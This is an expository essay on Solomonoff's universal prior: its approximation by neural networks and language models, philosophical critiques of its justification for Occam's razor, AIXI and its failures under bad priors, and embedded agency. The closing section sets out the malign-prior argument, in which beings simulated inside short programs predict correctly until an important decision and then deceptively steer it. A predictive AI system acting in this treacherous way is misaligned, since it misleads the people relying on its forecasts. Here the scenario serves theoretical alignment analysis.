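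The second term is never negative and is zero only if ρ equals ξ. A network with the lowest possible loss therefore predicts exactly as the mixture of all the sources does, including the Bayesian updating as it reads more of a string. If the sources are all the programs of a universal machine, chosen by coin flips, the mixture is M.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of random programs written in a language of seven instructions. They ran each program for at most 1,000 steps and used outputs of up to 256 symbols. Most random programs print nothing of interest, so the team chose instructions with unequal probabilities, which raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They proved that this still gives the universal prior of some other universal machine, as long as a program can compute the new probabilities,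 every finite program text keeps a positive probability, and the probability of a text tends to zero as it gets longer.

Larger networks had lower losses, and all the networks had losses below a bound that Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated from the program behind each string, after removing its superfluous instructions. Beating this bound doesn't show that the networks came close to M. The bound counts only one program per string, while M adds up the weights of all programs that print it, so M's own loss could be well below the bound. The networks' loss increased with the length of the program behind the string. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal predictors.

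For simpler families of sources, researchers can calculate the ideal predictions and compare them with a network's. Genewein and colleagues review several such tests. Networks matched the exact Bayesian predictor for coins of unknown bias, and nearly matched it for coins whose bias changes at unknown times and for sources in which the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. But the agreement holds only for data like the training data. On strings four times as long as those in training, transformers failed badly on the last of these tasks, while the exact method works at any length.

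*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) proposes feeding random bits through a randomly chosen machine, then feeding the output through another, and so on. It proves that, under controlled conditions, each round brings the data closer to a universal distribution, though the process may never reach one.

Li and Teng (2026) proved in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that when a trained network only comes close to the mixture, the effect on its predictions depends on how rare the source is. Let η be the amount by which the network's average loss exceeds the minimum, and w the weight of a particular source in the mixture. The extra prediction error is at most about η when averaged over all sources by weight, but for a single source it can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor.

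To show why, they construct a predictor that agrees with the mixture except after one opening string, where it guesses for the next N bits. If the mixture gives that opening probability q, the guessing adds at most qN bits to the average loss. But on a sequence that begins this way, the predictor learns nothing for N bits. Suppose a sequence has a 300-bit program, as in the previous section, and the network's average loss is within η = 10^-6 bits of the minimum. With w = 2^-300, η/w is about 2^280, so the guarantee is useless for any amount of data that anyone could read.

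M would learn this sequence after about 300 bits, but a nearly perfect copy of M may never learn it, because random sampling would produce the program about once in 2^300 attempts and the training loss hardly depends on it. Li and Teng show that if the test data come from a new mixture in which no source has more than C times its old weight, the error is at most on the order of log C + Cη. They see this as a reason to add artificial training data for important but rare tasks. The generator experiments are an extreme case, since all their training sequences came from the family the network had to learn.

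### Language models and an exact posterior

Language models learn from human text, so nobody knows what mixture they approximate. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, compared language models with a small version of Solomonoff's predictor that can be calculated exactly. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 symbols for a machine with five instructions, gave the shorter ones more weight, and used the weighted programs to compute the probability of every possible answer to a task.

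Ozelim and Zenil tested 105 versions and configurations of language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, on two types of task. In the first, a model saw up to eight inputs with a hidden program's outputs and had to predict the output for a new input. In the second, it saw an output bit by bit and had to predict what came next. On the first type, the exact predictor was right 98 percent of the time after four examples. The models averaged 62 percent after eight examples, and the best reached 92 percent.

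The models' probabilities were much less accurate than their answers. Ozelim and Zenil could read the next-symbol probabilities of 46 models. For all but one, these were further from the exact predictor's probabilities than equal probabilities for 0, 1 and the end of the string would have been. One version of GPT-5.6 answered 86 percent of the questions correctly, but its probabilities were in the less accurate half.

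This gap does not prove that the models reason badly. The prompt told them that a fixed program had produced the examples, but not which machine it ran on, so a model with a different but reasonable prior would also score poorly. Programs of 13 symbols contain only about 30 bits, and the constant in the invariance theorem can easily be that large. Ozelim and Zenil accept that sequences this short can't rule out a universal prior based on another machine.

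The models' switches from right answers to wrong ones are harder to explain by a different prior. If all the examples are correct, each new one either raises the probability that a Bayesian predictor gives to the true program or leaves it unchanged. The predictor can still abandon a right answer while a wrong program fits the examples. The exact predictor did this about once for every nine tasks it solved, and it always recovered by the last example. The models lost one correct answer for every two they gained, and they ended up wrong in about a quarter of the cases where they had been right at some point. 41 percent of their wrong answers copied an output from the examples.

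*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses a similar reference, a mixture of 177,591 small programs, to argue that language models do not estimate Solomonoff's prior, but Genewein and colleagues count them among the most practical approximations of it so far.

### A bias towards simple functions

Even before training, networks are more likely to compute some functions than others. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes an experiment with small networks that have seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2^7 = 128 combinations of input values, so each function is a table of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 such tables. When the parameters were random, some tables were far more probable than others, and all the highly probable ones were simple.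 If all tables had been equally likely, nearly every network would have computed one that looks like coin flips. After training, networks also made more errors on new inputs when the function they had to learn was complex.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses several measures of complexity for functions with yes-or-no outputs and finds the same bias with each. Calculations for a single artificial neuron with random weights show it too. Functions that nearly always give the same answer are far rarer than functions with a balanced mixture of yes and no, but they receive a large share of the probability, so each is much more likely than a typical balanced function.

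This resembles the universal prior, but "simple" has a narrower meaning here. The 2018 experiment used Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the new blocks found while scanning a string. It is low for repetitive strings, but it would be about as high for the binary digits of π as for coin flips, because the digits of π show no excess of repeated blocks. The experiment is therefore evidence that networks prefer patterns that are easy to see, but it doesn't show whether they also prefer strings whose short program is well hidden.

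One could try to build the wider preference into training by rewarding short descriptions directly. Shaw et al. (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a training objective for transformers that does this. On a task that a simple algorithm solves, the objective favoured a simple solution that worked well on new data, but standard training methods failed to find that solution when they started from random parameters.

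## Does the universal prior justify a preference for simplicity?

Occam's razor is the preference for the simplest theory that fits the facts. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) contrast it with Epicurus's older principle of keeping every theory consistent with the observations. They argue that the universal prior satisfies both principles, because it keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

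The answer bears on David Hume's eighteenth-century question of what justifies any conclusion about the future from observations of the past. In the usual Bayesian answer, as Sterkenburg describes it, a prior expresses assumptions and the rules of probability determine how to revise them, but nothing justifies the assumptions themselves. Solomonoff's defenders hope for more. Li and Vitányi suggest in their textbook that his theory may solve Hume's problem rigorously, and Rathmanner and Hutter think one can argue that the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference is solved.

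Their main evidence is the guarantee that M learns every computable sequence, with a total log loss at most a constant above that of any computable predictor. In *Occam's data-compressor*, Sterkenburg reduces the argument to two premises: Solomonoff's predictors are biased toward simplicity, and they are reliable in essentially every case. The supposed conclusion is that a preference for simplicity is justified.

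### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper appeared, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a perfect learning machine is impossible. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Putnam required such a definition to eventually detect every computable pattern, because scientists would, and to be computable, because otherwise nobody could follow it. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, gives a short proof that no predictor can meet both requirements.

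The proof reuses an earlier construction. At each step, a program runs the given predictor and writes 0 if the predictor assigns 1 a probability above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it, and its log loss grows by at least one bit at every step.

We can try this on the rule that estimates the chance of a 1 as (a + 1)/(a + b + 2) after a ones and b zeros. The estimate starts at 1/2, so we write a 1. It rises to 2/3, so we write a 0, which brings it back to 1/2. The sequence that defeats the rule is therefore 101010…, a simple alternation. If we repair the predictor by giving half of its prior weight to this sequence, the same construction produces 01101010…, which is 01 followed by the old sequence, and the repaired predictor never learns it. Every further repair creates a new computable predictor that fails to learn some other sequence.

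Carnap replied that his published methods did not take the order of observations into account. For methods that did, he would consider only laws in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam's example was a law that everything at a prime-numbered place is red, which Carnap thought no physicist would take seriously. But his restriction also excludes the binary digits of π, which never settle into a repeating cycle. If the last hundred bits, say, always determined the next one, the sequence would eventually have to repeat, because there are only finitely many blocks of a hundred bits.

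Putnam believed that scientists avoid the problem because they do not follow a fixed formula. They wait for people to propose hypotheses and use the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If someone proposes the true hypothesis, scientists will eventually accept it and keep it. But no program can list exactly the computable sequences, so any computable source of hypotheses either omits some of them or includes programs that stop producing output. Sterkenburg points out that a Bayesian could also use hypotheses proposed by others. Putnam's proof therefore applies to every fixed method, not just Carnap's.

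Defenders of M can argue that if no computable predictor learns every computable sequence, being incomputable is not a fault particular to M. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka concluded in 1965 that an optimal strategy, if there is one, cannot be computable.

### Levin's escape and its price

How far from computable must such a predictor be? Levin's semimeasures keep the distance small, by a trick that also works for functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the functions f_1, f_2, f_3 and so on whose programs always halt. Then

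g(n) = f_n(n) + 1

would be another such function, but it differs from every function on the list. The argument fails if we also admit functions whose programs sometimes run for ever. Where f_n(n) has no value, g(n) has none either, so g can be on the list.

Similarly, no computable probability measure dominates all the others, because Putnam's construction would defeat it. Levin widened the class to include every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below. Some members of this larger class, including M, dominate all the rest. M seems to meet Putnam's first condition in full and his second in a weaker form, since a program can produce estimates of M(x) that only get better.

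A predictor, however, needs the conditional probability M(1|x) = M(x1)/M(x). As a program finds more inputs that print x, its estimates of the numerator and the denominator both rise, so the ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the inputs found so far for x have a total weight of 2^-20, and three quarters of that weight belongs to inputs that continue with a 1, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 75 percent. If the program then finds an 18-bit input that prints x followed by a 0, the total weight rises to 5 × 2^-20 and the estimate drops to 15 percent.

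Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that no program can approximate M's conditional probabilities from below. Sterkenburg has a simpler proof, which applies Putnam's idea to M itself.

Suppose such a program exists. We run it side by side on the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on, until its estimate for another 1 exceeds 1/2 on one of them. This must happen because the sequence 111… is computable, so M's probability of another 1 approaches 1. We write down that string and put a 0 after it. Then we repeat the search with more ones added after the 0, and so on forever. The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many zeros. Since the estimates never exceed the true values, M gives each of these zeros a probability below 1/2, and its loss on each is more than one bit. M's total loss on the sequence is therefore infinite, but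 its loss on any computable sequence is finite, so the program cannot exist.

M's predictions are only *limit-computable*. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but nobody can tell when they are close. Leike and Hutter consider limit-computability the minimum requirement for a useful ideal, since one can stop the program at any time and take its latest estimate. Solomonoff's normalized version of M is still limit-computable. But Leike and Hutter show that removing the contribution of every program whose output ends produces a prior that, for some universal machines, is not.

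Sterkenburg doubts that limit-computability makes M usable for prediction. Anyone who makes a prediction has to stop the calculation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's proof applies to it. Without such a rule, a computer can't make the prediction.

He also considers a defence modelled on Hans Reichenbach, who argued that induction succeeds if any method does. On this view, M need not learn everything that nature might produce, so the defence would not have to assume that nature is computable. That assumption is hard to justify. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature was not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". M would only have to do about as well as any possible method, and it does match every semimeasure in Levin's class up to a constant loss.

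But if M counts as a possible method even though its predictions are only limit-computable, then other limit-computable predictors should count too, and M does not match all of them. Putnam's construction also works on these predictors if we replace the ordinary computer with a machine that can solve the halting problem. For any given limit-computable predictor, it then produces a limit-computable sequence on which that predictor fails. The same argument applies at every higher level of incomputability. The mathematical guarantee is correct, but the predictors it covers are not "all possible methods."

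### The choice of machine

Someone with unlimited computing power would still have to choose a universal machine. The invariance theorem limits how much the results from two given machines can differ, but a designer can choose machines that make that limit as large as he likes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that mixing any universal prior with any hypothesis in Levin's class, in any proportion, gives another universal prior.

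Given a reasonable universal machine U, we can build a machine V that first reads ten bits. If all ten are zeros, V runs U on the rest of the input. Otherwise it prints a million zeros followed by ones forever. V is also universal, because adding ten zeros to the front of any program for U gives an equivalent program for V. Yet after a million zeros, V's prior gives a 1 a probability of more than 99.9 percent, whereas U's prior would give another zero a high probability.

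This resembles a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He made up the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both hypotheses. Which one is simpler depends on the language, because "green" is the more complicated idea in a language that has a basic word for "grue". Similarly, a switch after a million zeros has a short description on the machine V.

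If the switch does not happen, one more zero refutes the hypothesis to which V gives the most weight, and from then on V's predictions are the same as U's. On any sequence, V's total log loss is at most ten bits higher than U's.

A larger bias takes more data to overcome. Suppose W reads a thousand bits. If they are all zeros, it runs U on the rest of its input, and otherwise it copies the rest to the output. W's prior gives almost all its weight to a fair coin. The 928-bit program for π has a weight of about 2^-1928 in it, so W needs about 1,930 bits of π, instead of at most about 930, before it predicts the next one well. If W reads eight billion bits instead of a thousand, its predictions for the gigabyte that ChaCha20 produced are about the same as a fair coin's from beginning to end. Another universal machine could have a one-bit program for that file and predict nearly all of it correctly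 from the start. As Sterkenburg notes, two universal priors can give the same string probabilities in any ratio.

The choice of universal machine is usually said to matter only up to a constant. Leike and Hutter accept this for prediction. On a computable sequence, changing the machine changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant, and in that sense prediction works on any universal machine. They add that if the shortest program for the sequence has more than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors. A constant becomes negligible over a long enough sequence, but it can matter early on. A loss of a thousand extra bits is one millionth of a bit per prediction over a billion predictions, but over the first thousand it is one bit per prediction, which is as bad as guessing.

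In 2010, Markus Müller looked for an objective way to weight universal machines, which might have ruled out machines like V and W as unnatural. He considered a random walk from one machine to another, in which a move is more likely when the program translating between them is short. If the proportion of time spent on each machine settled to a fixed value, that value would be the machine's weight. But the walk has no stationary distribution, so it doesn't provide these weights.

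Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translation programs to and from some reference machine. This would exclude the version of W that reads eight billion bits, because running U on it takes an eight-billion-bit prefix. It would not exclude V, because U can imitate V with a few lines of code and V can imitate U with ten bits. Yet their predictions for what follows a million zeros are almost completely different. Leike and Hutter object that the proposal only replaces the choice of machine with the choice of a reference machine.

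Rathmanner and Hutter make the remaining arbitrariness look less troubling by arguing that inductive reasoning needs a prior just as deductive proofs need axioms. They compare Solomonoff's prior to set theory, whose axioms are enough for nearly all of mathematics although nobody derives them from anything more basic. This is a fair defence of using some universal prior, but it treats the prior as an assumption, so it offers no answer to Hume beyond the modest Bayesian one.

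### Agreement in the long run

Defenders can also argue that the choice of machine stops mattering once there are enough data. Given any two universal priors, each assigns every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns it. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 then implies that if the data come from a computable source, the two priors' predictions eventually agree with probability one. This still allows exceptions with probability zero, and some pairs of universal priors never come to agree on certain sequences.

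V and U show both how this works and its weakness. They agree after a million and one zeros, but the designer of V could have chosen 10^100 instead of a million. The theorem sets no limit on how long agreement can take, so it is little help to someone who has to decide today whether a long run of zeros will continue.

The philosopher Sven Neth found a further problem in 2023, which Sterkenburg summarizes as a dilemma. Defenders respond to the objection that M is incomputable by pointing to computable approximations, and to the objection that it depends on the machine by pointing to agreement in the long run. Neth argued that they can't give both answers, because the approximations need not agree even in the long run.

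Putnam's construction shows why. Suppose P is an approximation of M that uses only programs up to a certain length and stops each of them after a certain number of steps. P is computable, so there is a computable sequence on which it never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2. Now let Q be an approximation of the same kind, with limits high enough to include a program that runs P and prints this sequence. Q soon predicts the sequence with near certainty, while P never does better than guessing, however much data it receives.

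We could accept only approximations that always end up agreeing with each other. But if P is one of them, all of them must fail on the sequence that defeats P. They would all miss the same computable pattern, which is the kind of failure M was supposed to avoid.

A defender may answer that P and Q are only estimates of M with different errors. This is reasonable if the limits can keep rising, because the estimates then converge to M's value for any given string. But a forecaster whose computer has fixed limits predicts with P or Q, and on some computable sequences, buying the faster computer affects every prediction from then on.

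### Is it the short programs that make M reliable?

Sterkenburg thinks that even if we set all these problems aside and grant that M is reliable, it doesn't follow that its preference for short programs makes it reliable. This is his most damaging objection, since it would stand even if somebody found a natural machine and a way to compute M.

The proof that M learns every computable sequence uses only dominance, which follows from giving every hypothesis some positive weight, as long as the weights add up to at most one. V gives nearly all its weight to a strange hypothesis about a million zeros, and it also learns every computable sequence. In Sterkenburg's view, dominance is what makes a predictor good under this theory, and it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

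He supports this with a theorem about how we describe the priors. In the usual definition, a universal machine reads its program from fair coin flips, which makes short programs more probable than long ones. Suppose instead that the coin lands heads six times in ten, and that we write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A program of ten ones then has a probability of about 0.006, while a program of nine zeros has a probability of about 0.0003, although it is shorter. But each prior we get from the biased coin is also the prior of some other universal machine fed with a fair one. The same prior can therefore be described as favoring short programs or as favoring something else.

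*The Wrong Razor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for finite sets of hypotheses. Any prior that gives all of them positive probability is within a factor of two of one that prefers short descriptions in some code. Shannon's method produces such a code by giving a hypothesis with probability P a code word of −log2 P bits, rounded up. If someone gives 60 percent to "a million zeros, then ones" and 10 percent to "all zeros", the code words have one bit and four bits. The corresponding weights, 1/2 and 1/16, match these probabilities to within a factor of two. Saying that a prior favors simplicity therefore rules out none of these priors until we choose the code.

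One reply is that every prior over all programs must, in a sense, favour short ones in the end. The weights add up to at most one, so only finitely many programs can have a weight above one in a million, or above any other positive limit. Every program beyond some length must therefore fall below that limit. But the argument doesn't specify where the decline begins, so a prior can still give a particular billion-bit program more weight than any shorter one.

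Solomonoff's defenders also appeal to indifference. If we have no reason to prefer one input of a given length to another, all inputs of that length should be equally probable. Short programs then receive more weight without anyone assuming a preference for them, because many more inputs begin with a short program than with a long one. The biased coin weakens this argument, because the guarantee holds equally well when a biased coin generates the inputs. The machine V weakens it too. We have to choose a machine before we can be indifferent between its inputs, and treating V's inputs alike leads to the opposite prediction about what follows the millionth zero.

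Sterkenburg (2016) argues in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that M's supposed preference for simplicity is really an assumption of *effectiveness*, meaning roughly that some kind of program generates the data. A sequence with a billion-bit program satisfies this assumption as well as a row of zeros does. Solomonoff's predictors may be reliable, but that supports including all computable hypotheses, while the argument for Occam's razor needs a reason to rank the simpler ones higher.

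### What counts as an approximation?

Solomonoff thought M could be useful even though it can't be computed. In 1997 he called it a kind of "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. On this view, we should judge real methods by how closely they approximate M, and improve them by allowing more programs and more time. Philosophers use the ideal of a perfectly rational person in the same way, though nobody can fully imitate one.

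Sterkenburg objects that every computable method already approximates some version of this ideal. A gambler might always believe that a 1 is due after several zeros. We can design a universal machine that follows the gambler's rule if its first input bit is 0. If the first bit is 1, the machine waits for a billion steps and then imitates U. If we approximate this machine's universal prior by stopping programs after a million steps, we get only the gambler's rule. As we raise the limit, the approximations approach the machine's full universal prior. The gambler's rule therefore approximates the ideal in the same formal sense as a well-designed learning program does.

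For the same reason, he sees little content in the advice to approximate M, which amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible. Any actual method has to leave some out, and we can't learn from the theory which omissions will do the least harm over the next thousand predictions. He applies this to the finding that neural networks favour functions with low Lempel–Ziv complexity. This bias may well help to explain why networks do well on real data, but describing it as a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior adds nothing to the explanation. Researchers still have to find out which kinds of data the bias suits.

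The objection is strongest against someone who chooses the machine after seeing the method. If we fix the machine in advance, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did when they trained networks on the output of random programs, "close to M" has a definite meaning and the gambler's rule is not close. But a method's success would then support only that machine's prior on the data in question, and would not show that simplicity in general is a sign of truth.

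### A reason to trust short rules

A different argument for Occam's razor avoids most of these difficulties. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a recent paper in which Sterkenburg himself defends the razor using statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from samples. He calls this an honest justification because it does not assume that the true hypothesis is simple.

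A basic result of the theory gives the idea. Suppose we want a rule that sorts emails into wanted and unwanted ones, and we test candidate rules on m examples drawn independently from the same source. A rule that is wrong at least 5 percent of the time gets all m examples right with a probability of at most 0.95^m. There are fewer than 2^101 rules of up to 100 bits. So the probability that any bad rule among them fits all the examples is at most

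2^101 × 0.95^m.

For m = 1,455, this is about one in a hundred. So if we find a rule of at most 100 bits that fits 1,455 examples, we can be fairly confident that it will be wrong on fewer than 5 percent of new emails. For rules of up to 1,000 bits, we would need about 13,600 examples to be equally confident.

This is the counting argument for incompressible strings in another form. Short programs are so few that one of them is unlikely to match a large amount of data by accident. The argument doesn't require a natural machine either. It works for any language, or even an arbitrary list of 2^101 rules, as long as we choose it before we see the examples. An accidental match is unlikely because there are few candidates, and limiting their length is a convenient way to keep the number small.

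The conclusion is weaker than the one Solomonoff's defenders wanted. A short rule that fits plenty of data will probably keep working if new cases come from the same source as the old ones, but the argument does not show that a short rule is likely to exist. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* remains sceptical about how much this helps people who have to make decisions. If every rule of up to 100 bits fails on the examples, and a 200-bit rule and a 300-bit rule both fit, the calculation gives no reason to prefer the shorter one unless there are enough examples to rule out accidental fits among all the 200-bit candidates.

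## What do theories of ideal agents use the prior for, and where does it fail them?

The argument for trusting short rules assumed that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, but an agent that acts on its predictions changes the data it sees next. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's prior to such agents and defined AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power and no knowledge of the world beyond the prior.

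At each step t, the agent takes an action a_t and receives a *percept* e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. If the agent's life ends at step m, AIXI takes the action

a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) × M(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m).

Each Σ sums the results for all possible percepts, each max takes the result of the best action, and argmax returns the best action. M(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m), the universal prior for worlds that respond to the agent, is the probability that a universal machine prints these percepts if coin flips supply its program and it can read each action as the agent takes it. AIXI considers every program that would have turned its past actions into its past percepts, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing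 in the same way.

The formula also accounts for the value of experimenting. Suppose the left of two buttons always gives a reward of 0.5, while the right one has a 0.2 probability of always giving 1 and a 0.8 probability of always giving 0. With one press remaining, the left button is better. With ten remaining, pressing left every time gives 5. Trying the right button once, and switching to the left if it gives 0, yields 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 × 0.5 = 5.6 on average, so AIXI tries the right button.

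### Bad priors for agents

The value of trying the right button depends on the prior, and a bad enough prior can stop the agent from ever trying it. Leike and Hutter show how to build such a prior for any computable *policy*, which is a rule that fixes an action for every possible history. Their construction uses a world that behaves exactly as M predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. The new prior gives this world a weight of 1/2 and M a weight of ε/2, for a small number ε. As we saw for prediction, a mixture of this kind is itself a universal prior. Leike and Hutter call it the *dogmatic prior*.

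If ε = 0.01 and the policy is "always press left", the punishing world is 100 times as probable as M, so the expected average reward after pressing right is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. Pressing left gives a reward of 0.5, so AIXI presses left forever, even if pressing right would have given 1 every time. It departs from the policy only if it expects the policy to yield almost no reward.

No amount of data corrects this, because the punishing world and M give the same probability to everything that happens while the agent presses left, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. The agent could refute the threat only by pressing right, which it never does because it expects to be punished. A predictor can recover from a bad prior more easily because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted. The prior from machine V predicted ones after a million zeros, but one more zero was enough to correct it.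 By Leike and Hutter's count, running a good machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes only seven extra bits when ε is 0.01. Those seven bits would add at most seven bits to a predictor's total log loss, but they can make the agent lose half of all the reward it could ever have earned.

The dogmatic prior can even make AIXI bad at a prediction game that pays 1 for each correct bit. If the policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI follows it and earns 1/3 per bit, while guessing by coin toss earns 1/2 on average. The prior doesn't have this effect on an agent that cares only about its next reward, because when that agent expects the policy to be wrong, following it would earn 0 and disobeying can't earn less.

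These results also undermine earlier arguments by Hutter and others that AIXI is optimal. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward over all computable worlds, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same machine as the agent. But Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on another machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and that if the test uses certain machines, an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum. AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one, but every policy has this property. Whenever a rival policy would act differently, there is a computable world that, from the first difference onwards, always rewards the original choice and punishes the rival's.

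Leike and Hutter trace the failure to too little exploration. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores more, and its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero on every universal machine. A serious drawback is that this agent has to try actions it expects to be disastrous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap it cannot escape, because the best achievable value is then low too.

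### Worlds that contain the predictor

Another difficulty, which a better machine would not remove, is that AIXI is defined as separate from the world it predicts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. A real agent is part of the world it predicts, so its computer obeys the same physics as everything else, and people and other machines react to what it does.

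M is guaranteed to predict well in worlds that a program can simulate, but no program can simulate a world that contains M, because M is incomputable. For example, if a device used Putnam's construction on M, always printing the bit to which M assigns the lower probability, M would have a log loss of at least one bit at every step. The loss bound still holds, so no computable predictor does better than M by more than a constant, but they all do about as badly as guessing. Two AIXIs that meet face a similar problem, because each is part of the other's world and neither has a hypothesis that describes the other correctly.

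Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct repair, which treats the agent's actions as data. They write the history as a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts and apply M to all of it. In this model, which they call *joint AIXI*, a program gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so the agent's choices become evidence about what kind of world it is in.

The model can fail in a very simple world, where each percept copies the action before it. Wyeth and Hutter show this by applying the earlier result that M may never learn the predictable bits of a sequence. For some sequences of actions, the probability that M gives to the whole series of percepts tends to zero, while the probability that AIXI's own prior gives to it never falls below a fixed positive value. With Solomonoff's normalization, the predictions converge to the correct percepts in every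 deterministic computable world, whatever the agent does. It is not known whether they also converge in worlds that involve chance. It is also not known whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure, since the proof lets an adversary choose them.

A more ambitious repair widens the class of hypotheses to include worlds that contain such agents. It uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. The oracle answers questions of the form "does this program print 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids a contradiction. Suppose a program asks whether it will itself print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be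 false. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so a random answer is allowed.

A version of AIXI that uses such an oracle can belong to its own class of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this to define agents that predict their own actions together with their percepts. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that contains the agent. The true universe is among the hypotheses, a condition called a *grain of truth*, so the agents' predictions converge to the right probabilities even when several agents predict one another.

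The prior also affects how these agents treat each other. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, so the prior gives more weight to worlds in which other agents resemble the predicting agent. Suppose two identical agents must separately decide whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so in classical game theory both should defect. An agent of the new kind takes its own cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate too, so it cooperates. People who think a choice should depend only on what it causes will reject this reasoning. The repair therefore solves the prediction problem by relying on one side of a dispute about rational choice.

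Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the reflective version of AIXI, partly because some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which gives a way to approximate the agent. The one serious limitation they name is that the agent still has unlimited computing power. The theory therefore can't easily describe an agent that improves itself by speeding up its own calculations.

### The malign-prior argument

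In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argued that the universal prior may be *malign*. He meant that some of the programs in it contain intelligent beings who could manipulate its predictions. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in detail. It has five steps:

1. M does not penalize a program for running a long time, so a very short program can simulate a whole universe. Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid, has rules that fit into a few bytes and produces very complicated patterns.
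2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings evolve and spread.
3. The program must also specify which part of the universe to print, such as the state of one cell every thousand steps. Beings who understand their own physics can work out which cells a short program would read, and take control of them.
4. The beings may care about what happens in other universes. If so, they have a motive to find out where somebody is using M to make an important decision, to simulate that person's observations, and to write them into the cells.
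5. They write the correct observations until the decision comes, then write whatever will lead the person to decide as they want.

If this roundabout program is shorter than the direct program for the same observations, M gives it more weight. Xu illustrates how a roundabout program can be shorter with an imaginary version of Python in which the programmer has to type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to type one command that runs ordinary Python text, and put the real program in that text. Any safety features of the new language are then useless, because nearly every program bypasses them.

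Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then switch without containing an instruction to switch. The program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe, and the switch follows from what the universe's inhabitants decide to do. This answers the objection that such a program must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly.

The guarantee on M's errors limits the damage. The beings can't keep control over predictions that somebody checks in the long run, because a program that prints a wrong bit drops out of the mixture.

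But the bound doesn't specify when the errors happen, and one error may be enough. Beings who predict a billion bits correctly and get the next one wrong lose their weight in the mixture, but they may already have got what they wanted. Some predictions are also never tested. If a forecast of disaster persuades people to cancel a rocket launch, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. The error bound therefore counters the argument when a forecaster gets plenty of feedback and can survive a few mistakes, but it helps little when everything depends on a single answer.

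### Would such programs be short enough?

Xu estimates that the beings' universe could take as few as 16 bytes to specify: about 6 for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for the choice of cell. He gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes and compares it with the million or so bytes of observations that would precede any important use of M. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the honest program has to account for the same million bytes, so only the difference in length between the two programs matters.

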